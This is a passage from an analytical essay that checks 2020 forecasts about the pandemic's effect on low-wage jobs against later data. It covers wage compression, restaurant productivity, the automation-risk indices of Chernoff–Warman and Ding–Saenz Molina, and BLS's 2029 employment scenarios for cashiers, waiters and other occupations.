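| 90th | 12.2% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Since 2020, low-paid workers have gained on high-paid ones mainly because growth slowed far more at the top. The Cleveland Fed also compared real pay with what it would have been had the 2015–19 trend continued. Pay at the 10th percentile was above that trend for several years but slipped below it in the third quarter of 2025. At the 25th percentile, hourly pay was more than $0.60 below the trend. The trend is a demanding benchmark because it came from the long boom whose end worried Autor and Reynolds. Still, the labor shortage mostly kept low pay on its earlier path through a pandemic and a burst of inflation, rather than speeding up its growth.

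Most of the wage compression has survived. Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, followed hourly wages to November 2025 and found that low-wage workers had kept nearly all their relative gains, though their real wages grew little that year. O'Trakoun (2026), in *Rising Inequality at the Bottom*, used weekly earnings and found that earnings for the bottom tenth had grown more slowly than the median since 2023. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th had nonetheless stayed flat, below its 2010s level.

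The labour market had loosened by then. Unemployment rose to 4.4% in December 2025, and firms were hiring at rates last common in 2013. Annual pay growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, before adjusting for inflation, peaked at 8.0% in October 2022, by Poleg's calculation, and slowed to 3.6% by April 2026, according to American Default, a site that tracks the Atlanta Fed's figures. Pay growth has since shown signs of picking up. In September, CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* (2026) linked stronger pay growth to switching jobs, and the Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026) put raises for all job changers at 5.0% in August, compared with 3.6% for people who stayed in their jobs.

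This slowdown gives little support to the 2020 forecast. Autor and Reynolds expected too few low-wage jobs right after the pandemic, as offices emptied and firms kept their labour-saving methods. The slowdown came five years later, after a boom, and the Economic Policy Institute attributes it to tariffs, deportations and federal layoffs.

### Offices and city centres

Working from home lasted, as Autor and Reynolds forecast, but the collapse in demand for service workers that they expected to follow mostly did not happen. Restaurants are the largest employer among the services they listed. *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues, 2025) reports that restaurants' inflation-adjusted sales were about 20% above their 2015–19 average and employment was about 5% above it. Pay also suggests that demand did not collapse, since average earnings in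 the lowest-paid third of occupations, which includes cooks and cleaners, grew ten percentage points more than in the highest-paid third between early 2020 and mid-2023.

This evidence does not cleanly refute the forecast. Restaurant employment was growing before the pandemic, so 5% above the 2015–19 average is close to the 2019 level and probably below the old trend. Pay can also rise while jobs decline if workers leave an occupation faster than demand falls. The predicted contraction may therefore have taken the form of lost job growth, but it was far too small to produce a surplus of workers.

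Autor told Aventine that people at home would eat out less and spend more on hot tubs and home improvements, and that some new restaurants would open in the suburbs. He underestimated how much restaurant food people would take home.

Autor and Reynolds called a partial reversal of the urban boom "plausible, though far from certain" and expected the crisis to moderate the boom rather than end it. The outcome has been close to this. About a fifth of the office space in large American metropolitan areas was empty by 2024, a record. New York and San Francisco lost residents between 2020 and 2022 and have regained some since.

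They also expected low-paid city workers to be the ones hurt. That forecast is harder to judge. Autor, Dube and McGrew found tight labour markets in thinly populated states such as Idaho and North Dakota, and looser ones in New York, California and Massachusetts. But those last three states also had long lockdowns, and state averages cannot separate the effect of closed restaurants from the effect of empty offices.

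### Large firms and the labour share

Autor and Reynolds called the shift to large firms far less speculative than their forecast about cities. They expected a wave of small-business closures to drive the shift, but that wave gave way to a boom in new firms. The Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and about 5.4 million in 2021, and the yearly total has stayed above 5 million since. Many applicants never hire anyone, so applications overstate the number of new employers.

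Employment did move slowly towards larger firms. Firms with fewer than 500 workers employed about 47% of private-sector staff shortly before the pandemic and about 46% shortly after it. That share had already been falling for years, so the drop looks like a continuation of the old trend. The average restaurant site also shrank, from 19.0 employees in 2019 to 17.9 in 2022, but this does not show whether big chains gained on independent owners, since a chain can own many small sites.

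The labour share fits the forecast better. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for non-farm businesses, it fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It has fallen since 2019 by at least the one or two points Autor predicted. The labour share can fall while pay at the bottom rises, because low-paid workers can gain relative to other workers even as profits grow faster than wages.

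However, the labour share had been falling since about 2000, as Autor and Reynolds pointed out, so extending that decline would have given the right direction without a theory of the pandemic. The record low also came five years later, and the mass failure of small firms in 2020 that was supposed to cause it did not happen.

### Restaurants with fewer staff per meal

The clearest measurement of leaner staffing comes from restaurants. Their real sales per employee had been flat since 1992. They fell by more than 20% at the start of the pandemic, then rose to about 15% above the old level and stayed there. Staff did not work longer hours, averaging 25.1 a week in 2022–24 compared with 25.6 in 2018–19.

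Goolsbee and his colleagues looked for the cause of the gain in sales per employee in mobile phone records and card payments from more than 100,000 fast-food and other limited-service restaurants across over 600 brands. The data do not identify employees, so they counted any phone's stay of more than four hours as a worker's shift. Demand had recovered, so its temporary collapse could not explain a lasting gain. Restaurants had not grown larger, which ruled out economies of scale. Visits per employee also rose, so the gain did not come just from higher prices.

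Customers had begun making shorter visits. About half of visits lasted ten minutes or less before the pandemic, and more than 60% did by the end of 2022. Goolsbee and his colleagues followed individual restaurants over time and found that those whose share of short visits grew most also had the largest gains in sales per employee. Applying that relationship to the average change in visit lengths implies a productivity gain of 11.3%, most of the industry's increase. The implied gain was about 22% at McDonald's and under 5% at Domino's and Pizza Hut, which already sold much of their food for takeaway or delivery before the pandemic.

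They conclude that takeaway and delivery caused the surge. Customers who eat at home do their own clearing and washing up, and a kitchen can serve them alongside its other customers without hiring. The evidence is a correlation between shorter visits and higher productivity, and it explains the whole surge only if the shorter visits caused the higher productivity. A change in the phone data in May 2022 also disrupted the last months of the series.

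Autor and Reynolds were partly right. They predicted that restaurants would need fewer workers per unit of sales, even after the virus receded. The saving came from customers' new habits, however, rather than from owners replacing staff with machines during a shortage. Software contributed, since many customers order on their phones, but Goolsbee and his colleagues did not separate the effect of ordering apps from that of takeaway itself. Higher productivity did not shrink the industry, because sales grew faster than output per worker.

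Autor made a more specific forecast about meatpacking, telling Aventine that there would be "much more automation in meat processing" five years later than there would have been without the virus. Checking this would require a count of the machines in American slaughterhouses and an estimate of how many they would have bought anyway. The closest figures are worldwide counts of robots installed in food factories, which were still a small share of all robots installed in 2021.

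### Why no surplus of workers appeared

The essay assumed that once infections fell, millions of unemployed people would look for work at the same time. Government aid was one reason they did not have to take the first job on offer. Most rich countries paid employers to keep workers during lockdowns, but the United States relied mainly on larger unemployment benefits and cheques to households. Autor, Dube and McGrew suggest this approach loosened workers' ties to their old employers and gave low-income families enough savings to take their time finding work.

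Economists disagree about how much unemployment benefits mattered. Econlib's *David Autor's Mix of Insight, Error, and Confusion*, a reply to Autor's 2021 essay, disputed his premise that few people stay out of work when unemployment pays more than a job. Studies that Autor, Dube and McGrew cited found that the benefits had only a modest effect on how fast the unemployed found work. Raises for the lowest-paid quarter of workers kept accelerating for about a year after the federal supplement ended in September 2021, so benefits could have started the shortage but cannot have sustained it alone. That measure of raises is a twelve-month average, however, and lags behind events.

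Many people had also left the workforce. In *Is there a labor shortage* (Horrigan, Heggeness and colleagues, 2022), a panel of economists discussed how women, minorities and less-educated workers had lost the most jobs and were slowest to regain them. Others had retired early. In November 2022 Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell said early retirement might account for more than two million of a shortfall of about 3.5 million workers.

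The shortage then raised pay through job changes. People who had lost restaurant or hotel jobs could move to better-paying employers, and those who stayed could credibly threaten to leave. The share of young workers without a college education who changed employers each month rose from 3.2% before the pandemic to a peak of 4.0% in 2021, and was back to normal by 2023. Autor, Dube and McGrew could not tell how much of the rise came from workers' savings, broken ties to former employers or the discovery that better jobs existed.

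Autor and Reynolds had the economics of low pay right. In 2020 Autor said that an excess of low-paid jobs makes employers compete for workers, while a lack of them drives wages down. The first case describes 2021 and 2022 well, but they had forecast the second.

### The marks

The timing and cause marks below apply to whichever part of a forecast came true. The bottom row shows the score for the conclusion the four forecasts were meant to support.

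| Forecast | Outcome | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telepresence lasts and cuts service jobs | partly held | held | held |
| City centres thin out | partly held | cannot be scored | partly held |
| Employment concentrates in large firms and the labour share falls | partly held | cannot be scored | failed |
| Automation forcing leaves leaner staffing | partly held | held | partly held |
| Too few low-wage jobs, with tight labour markets years away | failed | failed | failed |

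Two timing marks are missing because Autor and Reynolds gave no dates for cities or large firms. The pandemic gets only part of the credit for less dense cities because New York was already losing residents to other parts of the country before 2020. It gets part of the credit for leaner staffing because the lockdowns made takeaway a habit, which is a different mechanism from the one Autor and Reynolds described.

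Autor and Reynolds hedged more than most forecasters of 2020. They described a best case in which every sector would recover quickly and the tight labour markets of the late 2010s would return, which is close to what happened. They called automation forcing "difficult to measure or quantify" and said that its long-run effect on ordinary workers was undetermined. They wrote that the government's response, above all the CARES Act, the March 2020 relief law, had gone further than almost any level-headed expert would have forecast. Another package, of $1.9 trillion, came eight months after their essay. These hedges soften the judgement on the four separate forecasts, but less so on the last row, because Autor and Reynolds put "certainly" in front of the claim that tight labour markets were years away.

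## The forecast that automatable jobs lost in 2020 would not return

Autor and Reynolds worried about how many low-wage jobs would exist after the pandemic. Other economists focused on automatable occupations, those whose tasks an index rates as easy for machines to take over. They argued that the lockdowns had hit these occupations hardest and that employers might install machines instead of hiring people back.

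Chernoff and Warman (2020), in *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, identified the occupations they considered most exposed but did not check whether people had lost jobs in them. In September 2020, Ding and Saenz Molina used monthly employment data to see whether such jobs were already disappearing.

### Scoring an occupation

Alex Chernoff of the Bank of Canada and Casey Warman of Dalhousie University built two indices from O\*NET, a US database that rates the tasks and working conditions of each occupation. Their measure of automation potential is an older one that economists call routine task intensity. For occupation $i$ it is

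$$RTI_i = RC_i + RM_i - NRA_i - NRI_i - NRM_i.$$

$RC$ is routine mental work, such as repeating the same task exactly, and $RM$ is routine manual work, such as keeping pace with a machine. The formula subtracts three kinds of work that are harder to reduce to a procedure: analysis ($NRA$), dealing with people ($NRI$), and manual work that needs dexterity or a sense of space ($NRM$). Chernoff and Warman put all five on a common scale before combining them, then rescaled the result so that the least routine occupation scored 0 and the most routine, tire builders, scored 1.

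The index of viral transmission risk averages four ratings: how close people work to others, how often they talk face to face, how often they are exposed to disease, and how much of the work is indoors. Dental jobs scored highest. Chernoff and Warman called an occupation high-risk if it scored at least 0.5 on both this index and the automation index. The largest such occupations were retail salespersons, secretaries and cashiers. Janitors scored high only on automation, while nurses and schoolteachers scored high only on transmission.

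A score of 0.5 means that an occupation lies halfway between the most and the least routine ones, not that it has a 50% chance of automation. Dental hygienists had a high automation score although they work by hand in patients' mouths all day, and Chernoff and Warman conceded that machines were unlikely to take over the whole job.

In the version that Chernoff and Warman (2021) released the next year, 17.9% of American workers held high-risk jobs. The share was 24.3% among women and 12.0% among men. Among women, it was about 32% for those without a bachelor's degree and 12% for those with one. Chernoff and Warman found more women than men in such jobs in all 26 countries they examined, and concluded that women with low to middling pay and education were most at risk.

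That conclusion has little to do with automation. In *Discussion of COVID-19 and Implications for Automation* (2021), Ayşegül Şahin of the University of Texas at Austin noted that women's and men's jobs had almost the same average automation scores, 0.451 and 0.444. Women's jobs had a higher average transmission risk, at 0.562 compared with 0.456 for men's. Women were more likely to work close to other people, but Şahin questioned whether that put them at greater risk of losing their jobs to robots.

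She also objected to treating the two risks separately. If the part of a job that spreads infection isn't routine, a high score on both indices overstates the danger. For instance, software could take over a dental hygienist's appointment records, which are routine, but the infection risk comes from cleaning teeth. The two risks seem to have had little to do with each other. About 46% of occupations passed the automation threshold and 34% passed the transmission threshold, while 15.3% passed both, close to the 16% or so expected by chance.

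### The 2.6 million jobs

Ding and Saenz Molina used a different index, which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University devised in 2013. Experts in machine learning judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended their judgements to the rest. Ding and Saenz Molina called an occupation "at risk" if the model gave it at least a 70% probability of automation. In January 2020, 61.3 million Americans worked in such occupations and 91.1 million in the others.

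By April the at-risk group had lost 21.9% of its jobs and the low-risk group 10.6%. By August the losses had shrunk to 8.7% and 4.4%. Allowing for rounding, the August difference is the 4.2 extra jobs lost per 100 that the study became known for. Across 61.3 million jobs, that is about 2.6 million extra losses.

This was a count of jobs "exposed to an elevated risk of being permanently automated", and Ding and Saenz Molina acknowledged that they could not observe machines taking over individual jobs. They expected most of the losses to be temporary, but warned that they could become permanent if the health crisis turned into a long economic one. They gave only "a tentative yes" to whether COVID-19 had forced automation. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave a firmer message in *During pandemic, more workers being replaced by robots, new study finds* (2020).

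The warning that lost automatable jobs would not return was based on the previous recession. From 2007 to 2010, at-risk occupations lost 9.7% of their jobs, while low-risk ones lost 0.4%. By 2018 the at-risk group was only 1.0% above its 2007 level, while the low-risk group had grown by 11.0%. Jaimovich and Siu had found the same pattern for routine jobs.

### Closed restaurants or new machines

Ding and Saenz Molina acknowledged that lockdowns could have produced this gap without any automation. In January 2020, 37.7% of at-risk jobs were in the hardest-hit services, such as restaurants, hotels and shops, compared with 19.2% of low-risk jobs. Workers could not do 76.8% of at-risk jobs from home, compared with 49.6% of low-risk jobs.

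In Ding and Saenz Molina's list of the worst-hit occupations, waiters, food preparation workers, dishwashers and restaurant hosts held 6% of all at-risk jobs in January 2020 but accounted for 24% of the at-risk jobs lost by August. The number of school bus drivers was down 56% in August, when most American schools are on holiday in any year. Some other figures look like noise from a household survey that reaches few people in each small occupation. For example, the number of file clerks rose 6% by April but was 26% below its January level by August.

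To deal with this objection, Ding and Saenz Molina compared at-risk and low-risk jobs that were similarly exposed to the pandemic. Among jobs that people could not do from home, the at-risk ones were still 5.7 points behind in August, but the gap had disappeared among jobs that people could do from home. At-risk jobs were 6.9 points behind in the hard-hit services and 5.8 points behind in non-service industries such as manufacturing and construction.

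The last of these figures is the best evidence for their case, since factories don't serve customers in person. But factories cut production in 2020, and when they do, assemblers are more likely to lose their jobs than engineers and managers. American factories also installed fewer robots that year than in 2019. Another weakness is that each comparison matches jobs on a single trait. A waiter and a paramedic both work close to people and cannot work from home, but only the waiter's workplace had to close.

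### What the index leaves out

The gap also depends heavily on how the index classifies a few large occupations. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, Frey and Osborne's experts had labelled restaurant servers as *not* automatable, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. There were 2.0 million waiters and waitresses in January 2020, and 39% of those jobs were gone by August. Moving this occupation to the low-risk group, as the experts' label implies, would cut the August gap from 4.2 points to about 2.5.

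Ding and Saenz Molina repeated their analysis with an index of how routine each job is, and found a much smaller gap. They suggested that the virus had hit many non-routine service jobs that newer technology might be able to do. The alternative explanation is that the virus hit jobs that involve customers, whether or not technology could do them.

The Frey and Osborne scores had also been a weak guide to which occupations would shrink. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, compared them with changes in employment from 2013 to 2021. Riskier occupations tended to do worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation between occupations. Employment grew by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, who had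 the lowest. ITIF thought it absurd to rate barbers and school bus drivers as easy to automate, and both were on Ding and Saenz Molina's list of the hardest-hit at-risk jobs.

### The follow-up studies

Later researchers had more months of data and better comparisons. Chernoff and Warman's 2021 version compared American employment in each month up to August 2021 with the 2018–19 average. Men's employment in high-risk occupations fell sharply at first, but the gap with other occupations had mostly closed by the end. Women's employment in high-risk occupations fell further and recovered less.

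Chernoff and Warman called this consistent with automation, but only one of several possible explanations. The recovery among men is evidence against automation as the cause, since a kiosk replaces male and female cashiers alike. The comparison is imperfect because men and women hold different high-risk jobs. But women also took on more of the childcare during school closures, which would have kept some of them from working in any job. Ding and Saenz Molina's data had shown the opposite pattern in August 2020, when at-risk jobs trailed low-risk ones by 5.2 points among men and 3.3 among women.

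#### Colombia

Bonilla-Mejía, Flórez and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Covid-19 Pandemic Fast-Tracking Automation in Developing Countries*, studied Colombia, where total employment fell by 11% in 2020. They adapted the Frey and Osborne scores to Colombian jobs, then used an event study to compare occupations with more and less automation potential in each month before and after the pandemic began. The outcomes were job openings at the public employment service and salaried employment in household surveys.

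Job openings and salaried jobs both fell more in automatable occupations, and the difference was still there in August 2021. At the start of the pandemic, the effect was almost twice as large for women as for men, but by the end the two were similar. Bonilla-Mejía and colleagues reasoned that disproportionate losses in automatable occupations would show that the pandemic was speeding up automation. However, most of the effect came from sectors under mobility restrictions, as it would if closures alone had caused it. Spending on machinery did recover quickly, but that does not show which jobs the machines affected. In the 2023 journal version, the difference no longer appeared to last.

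#### Austria

The study that comes nearest to isolating the infection motive is by Abeliansky, Prettner and Stöllinger (2023), in *Infection Risk at Work, Automatability, and Employment*. They reasoned that infection risk should reduce employment only where a machine could do the job. They tested this with Austrian survey data from 2015 to 2021, estimating

$$\ln L = \alpha + \beta_1 V + \gamma\,(V \times C) + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 R + \text{controls} + \varepsilon.$$

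$L$ is the number of people employed, or the hours worked, in a group of similar workers in one occupation. $V$ is the occupation's transmission score, adapted from Chernoff and Warman's, and $R$ is its routine score. $C$ is 1 in 2020 and 2021 and 0 in earlier years. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures whether the pandemic hurt riskier occupations more.

In automatable occupations, $\gamma$ was −0.077 for employment and −0.151 for hours, both statistically significant. In the other occupations it was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero, as the theory predicts. But these latter estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two groups is less certain than it appears, and for hours it could fairly easily be due to chance.

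The estimates also imply that few jobs disappeared. In an automatable occupation with average infection risk, the pandemic years reduced hours by about 7% but employment by only about 1%. Austria paid employers to keep staff on shorter hours, so a shop assistant's hours could fall because the shop was closed, without the job being lost to a machine.

The comparison with non-automatable occupations also doesn't rule out closures as the cause of the job losses. Many of the non-automatable jobs with a high infection risk are in hospitals and schools, where demand held up or the state kept paying, while many of the automatable ones are in shops and restaurants. The data end in 2021, too early to show which jobs returned after restrictions ended.

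#### American job advertisements

Job advertisements test the forecast more directly than employment figures because they show whether employers still want people for a job. Across 775 American occupations, online advertisements for those with higher automation scores fell after April 2020 relative to those for other occupations. Each extra point on an automation index with an average of about 100 was associated with roughly 30 fewer advertisements a month. Higher infection exposure was associated with more advertisements, probably because hospitals were hiring.

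The forecast was about occupations that combine the two risks. In these occupations, the extra decline was about one advertisement a month for each point of the combined score. It was indistinguishable from zero in the strictest version of the analysis, which allowed each occupation its own trend. The monthly estimates were also too imprecise to distinguish from zero after February 2021, when employers were starting to hire in large numbers and had to decide whether to refill the old jobs.

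In November 2021, Şahin similarly thought the mechanism plausible but the evidence inconclusive, and saw little sign of it in the vacancy data. She suggested that economists look instead at how many women and older workers were still willing to work. Employment can stay low because there are too few applicants or too few jobs, but only a lack of jobs fits the forecast.

### Looking for a trend break

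The remaining test is whether automatable occupations fell behind faster after 2019 than before. Michael Handel's 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics offers a model, although he was testing claims about robots and AI, not the pandemic. He compared job growth over successive decades in 27 occupations, from truck drivers to telemarketers, that well-known writings on automation had cited as vulnerable. Their combined employment grew by 8.5% from 1999 to 2009, when all jobs grew by 10.5%, and by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, when all jobs grew by 6.6%.

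So these occupations did slightly better relative to the rest of the economy in the decade when the new technology was supposed to be replacing them. Telemarketers did lose half their jobs between 2008 and 2018, but they had already lost 37% in the decade before, so the later loss may not be an effect of the new technology. Handel also noted that steep declines are rare. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of all jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade from 1999 to 2018.

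The table below applies the same idea to occupations grouped by automation risk. The American growth rates for 2010–18 are calculated from Ding and Saenz Molina's figures, and the last row comes from the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*. The rows are only roughly comparable because they draw on different surveys.

| Period | Place | High-risk occupations | Low-risk occupations |
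|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–10 | United States | −9.7% | −0.4% |
| 2010–18 | United States | about +12% | about +11% |
| January–August 2020 | United States | −8.7% | −4.4% |
| 2012–19 | 21 countries | +6% | +18% |

Kristen Broady of the Chicago Fed used the Frey and Osborne scores to group American occupations at high, moderate or low risk of automation, then compared their employment and pay in 2019 and 2024. Employment was weaker in the high- and moderate-risk groups than in the low-risk group over those five years, though pay rose in all three.

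The best evidence for the forecast is that, four years after the lockdowns, the occupations Ding and Saenz Molina considered at risk were still behind other occupations. This resembles the last recession, when the at-risk group lost ground in the slump and then grew at the same pace as the rest, so it did not catch up.

But the lag does not show that the trend changed in 2020. High-risk jobs had grown at a third of the speed of low-risk ones across the 21 countries in the OECD's data before the pandemic, so a forecast that they would simply keep lagging would also have been right. Some of the occupations in the American high-risk group, such as secretaries and data entry clerks, had been shrinking for a decade or more. Comparing only two dates also cannot show whether the gap opened, or began to widen faster, in 2020. The early figures did not look like a break, since routine jobs made up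 slightly more of American employment in May 2021 than their old trend implied.

A lag in an occupation also does not mean that its former workers lacked jobs. Less-educated Americans had regained their pre-pandemic employment rate by mid-2022.

### Toll collectors

The 500 toll collector positions on the Pennsylvania Turnpike are the clearest case of jobs that did not come back, as drivers kept paying tolls without collectors.

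Several conditions that rarely occur together made this possible. Collecting a toll is almost a single task, and electronic tags and number-plate cameras could already do all of it. Drivers lost nothing they valued when the collector went, whereas a diner who orders from a screen still needs somebody to cook and carry the food. The machines also did the work at full scale during the closure, so the operator could see that they were good enough before deciding about the staff. Ding and Saenz Molina had described this sequence, in which an employer tries a technology in an emergency, finds it satisfactory and has no reason to recall anyone.

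The number of hotel desk clerks had fallen by 57% by August 2020, and some hotels put in check-in kiosks. But hotels had few guests that summer and would have needed fewer clerks even without the kiosks.

Even for toll collectors, the pandemic only pulled forward job losses that would probably have happened by now anyway. The Pennsylvania Turnpike had planned before the virus to go fully cashless in the autumn of 2021, and other operators had done so years earlier, including the Golden Gate Bridge in 2013 and the Massachusetts Turnpike in 2016. The Pennsylvania collectors lost more than a year of work as a result of the earlier change. Their 500 jobs were also only about one in 5,000 of the 2.6 million that Ding and Saenz Molina counted as exposed.

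### The marks

The forecast was partly right. Occupations at high risk of automation in the United States still lagged in 2024, but the 2020 gap had shrunk by more than half within four months, and most of the workers found jobs.

The timing of this forecast cannot be scored, because neither pair of economists gave a date by which the jobs would be gone, and Ding and Saenz Molina's warning depended on a prolonged economic crisis, which did not happen.

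The forecast failed on cause, though this is uncertain because nobody has counted the machines that replaced workers in these occupations. The early losses were concentrated where lockdowns closed workplaces. The effect in Colombia did not last, the effect in Austria was mostly on hours, and American job advertisements barely reflected the combination of infection and automation risk. Judged on toll collectors alone, the forecast would score "held" on outcome and timing and "partly held" on cause.

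## The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' pandemic scenarios for 2029

In February 2021 BLS published figures that are easier to check than Ding and Saenz Molina's undated count of jobs that machines might take. It estimated how many cashiers, waiters, hotel clerks and other workers the United States would have in 2029 if the pandemic changed people's habits for good. BLS compared two scenarios, "moderate impact" and "strong impact", with a projection made from pre-pandemic data.

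### How BLS built the scenarios

BLS publishes ten-year employment projections every year. The 2019–29 projections came out in September 2020, but their data ended before the virus arrived. BLS used them as the baseline for its pandemic scenarios, so they serve as an estimate of employment without the pandemic.

In the moderate scenario, the main change is that more people work from home. They commute less, take fewer business trips and buy fewer lunches near the office, and firms build fewer offices. In the strong scenario, people also keep avoiding crowds and strangers. They eat out and travel less, see doctors by video more often, and use machines in many places where a person used to serve them.

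BLS fed these assumptions into its model at two points. One was final demand, which is spending by households, governments, investors and foreign buyers on finished goods and services. BLS set 2029 spending on restaurant meals 7% below the baseline in the moderate scenario and 12% below it in the strong one. It made the same cuts to hotel spending, and cut air travel by 5% and 10%. It raised spending at grocery stores by 5% in both scenarios, and on delivery services by 13% and 30%. The model then converted spending into jobs, using data on what each industry buys from the others and how many workers it needs. The 7% cut in restaurant spending led to 5.6% fewer jobs in restaurants and bars than in the baseline, and the 12% cut led to 9.7% fewer.

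The other point was the staffing pattern, the mix of occupations within an industry. Leaving aside the self-employed, the model calculates the number of people in occupation $o$ as

$$N_o = \sum_i s_{o,i}\,E_i,$$

where $E_i$ is employment in industry $i$ and $s_{o,i}$ is the share of that industry's jobs that belong to the occupation. Spending changes $E_i$. To represent self-checkout or online booking, BLS changed $s_{o,i}$ by hand, on the basis of its own research.

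For some occupations those judgements mattered more than the spending. Retail employed 84% of cashiers in 2020. The moderate scenario has 2% fewer retail jobs than the baseline and 7% fewer cashier jobs, and the strong scenario has 5% and 13% fewer. Most of the projected loss of cashiers therefore came from the assumption that stores would need fewer of them for the same sales.

BLS did not revise its projections of the labour force or the wider economy. The scenarios therefore leave out stimulus cheques and the labour shortage, both of which did a lot to shape low-paid work after 2020.

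The table gives 2029 employment levels in thousands of jobs. Most come from a comparison that BLS published later. Some of the 2019 levels, and all the figures for receptionists, are calculated from BLS's percentages and job changes.

| | 2019 | Baseline 2029 | Moderate 2029 | Strong 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 15,644 | 15,276 | 14,962 | 14,512 |
| Restaurants and bars | 12,065 | 12,942 | 12,221 | 11,688 |
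| Cashiers | 3,601 | 3,336 | 3,090 | 2,886 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,614 | 2,711 | 2,468 | 2,277 |
| Receptionists | 1,105 | 1,144 | 1,080 | 990 |
| Bartenders | 655 | 693 | 641 | 564 |
| Restaurant hosts | 430 | 465 | 383 | 352 |
| Hotel desk clerks | 277 | 257 | 247 | 216 |
| Travel and ticket clerks | 126 | 123 | 112 | 102 |

BLS's stated aim, repeated in its *Pandemic Alternate Scenarios Projections*, was to identify the industries and occupations whose future the pandemic had made most uncertain, not to make point forecasts. A wide gap between the baseline and the scenarios means an occupation's future is uncertain. The number of restaurant hosts could grow by 8% or shrink by 18%, while the number of chief executives would fall by about 10% in the baseline and in every scenario.

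It would be unfair, then, to fault BLS for missing a number by a few per cent. But the scenarios rest on claims about what people and firms would do, and we can judge whether those claims were right and whether BLS chose the uncertain occupations well.

### Cashiers, worked through

BLS projects only the final year of each decade, so it never said how many cashiers there should be in 2025. The simplest way to get a figure is to draw a straight line from the 2019 level to each 2029 level and read off the value six-tenths of the way along:

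$$L_{2025} = L_{2019} + 0.6\,(L_{2029} - L_{2019}).$$

There were 3,600,800 cashiers in 2019. The baseline projection for 2029 is 3,335,500, a loss of 265,300. If that loss is spread evenly over the ten years, the baseline figure for 2025 is about 3,441,600. The same calculation gives 3,294,200 in 2025 for the moderate scenario, which ends at 3,089,800 in 2029, and 3,172,100 for the strong scenario, which ends at 2,886,300.

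The actual number of cashier jobs in 2025 was 3,106,300, according to BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. This was 335,000 below the baseline line and 66,000 below the strong one. Cashier employment fell almost as much in six years as the moderate scenario projected for ten.

The straight line is crude because it leaves out the collapse in 2020 and the rebound, but it is a better guide than assuming that each occupation's share of jobs stays the same. Cashiers held 2.2% of American jobs in 2019, and the same share in 2025 would have meant 3.77 million cashiers.

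BLS now projects 2,905,700 cashiers in 2035. If the number falls steadily until then, there will be about 3.03 million in 2029, between the levels in the moderate and strong scenarios.

### The other industries and occupations

The next table repeats the exercise, again in thousands of jobs. The comparison year for hosts and hotel clerks is 2024, halfway along the line. The restaurant count is the average for February to May 2025. The table includes lines for bartenders and travel clerks but doesn't score them.

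| | Baseline line | Moderate line | Strong line | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 15,423 | 15,235 | 14,965 | 15,441 | on the baseline |
| Restaurants and bars | 12,591 | 12,158 | 11,839 | 12,347 | between baseline and moderate |
| Cashiers | 3,442 | 3,294 | 3,172 | 3,106 | below strong |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,673 | 2,527 | 2,412 | 2,284 | below strong |
| Receptionists | 1,129 | 1,090 | 1,036 | 948 | below strong |
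| Restaurant hosts (2024) | 447 | 406 | 391 | 430 | between baseline and moderate |
| Hotel desk clerks (2024) | 267 | 262 | 246 | 264 | between baseline and moderate |
| Bartenders | 678 | 646 | 600 | | not scored |
| Travel and ticket clerks | 124 | 118 | 112 | | not scored |

Across the seven scored rows, the baseline differed from the actual count by about 8% on average and each pandemic scenario by about 6%. The scenarios were somewhat more accurate than the baseline, which did not account for the pandemic, but most of the improvement came from cashiers, waiters and receptionists.

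The industries did better than BLS projected, but three of the five scored occupations did worse. Retail lost only 1% of its jobs between 2019 and 2025, but 14% of its cashier jobs. Employment in restaurants and bars grew about 2%, while the number of waiters fell 13%. Even in its strong scenario, BLS projected that waiter employment would fall only about ten percentage points more than the industry's over a decade. The actual gap reached 15 points in six years.

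Total employment also grew faster than the baseline projected. It rose from 162.8 million in 2019 to 170.3 million in 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, compared with about 166.4 million under the baseline. Retail only matched its projected number of jobs, so its share of all jobs fell to 9.1%, below the roughly 9.3% in the baseline.

The scenarios were less useful as a guide to uncertainty. BLS gave hosts the widest range of any occupation in the table, but there were as many hosts in 2024 as in 2019, only 4% below the baseline path. Receptionists had one of the narrower ranges, but their employment ended up 16% below the baseline path.

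### Why there are fewer cashiers

Online shopping explains a good part of the loss. Its share of American retail sales rose from 10.6% in 2019 to 14.5% in 2020 and 16.1% in 2024, so the share sold in shops fell from 89.4% to 83.9%, a drop of about 6%. If shops need cashiers in proportion to that share, online shopping would account for roughly half of the 12% fall in cashiers between 2019 and 2024. This estimate is rough because total sales also grew, which should have raised the need for cashiers, and some online orders still pass through a shop.

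The pandemic clearly sped up the shift to online shopping at first, raising its share by nearly four percentage points in a single year. The share rose by only 1.6 points over the next four years, apparently because many people who would have started shopping online later had already done so. Store pickup of online orders grew even faster. About 7% of the 500 largest American retailers with stores offered kerbside pickup before the pandemic, and nearly 44% did by mid-2020. BLS expected this to move work from cashiers to the people who pack the orders. Stockers and order fillers held 2.8 million jobs in 2024, and BLS projects 235,000 more by 2034.

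The other main candidate is self-checkout, which BLS named in January 2026 as the main reason to expect fewer cashiers, since customers scan and bag for themselves while one employee watches several machines. But stores were installing these machines well before 2020, and BLS had already allowed for them in its baseline. That is partly why it projected a 7% fall in cashier jobs even without a pandemic.

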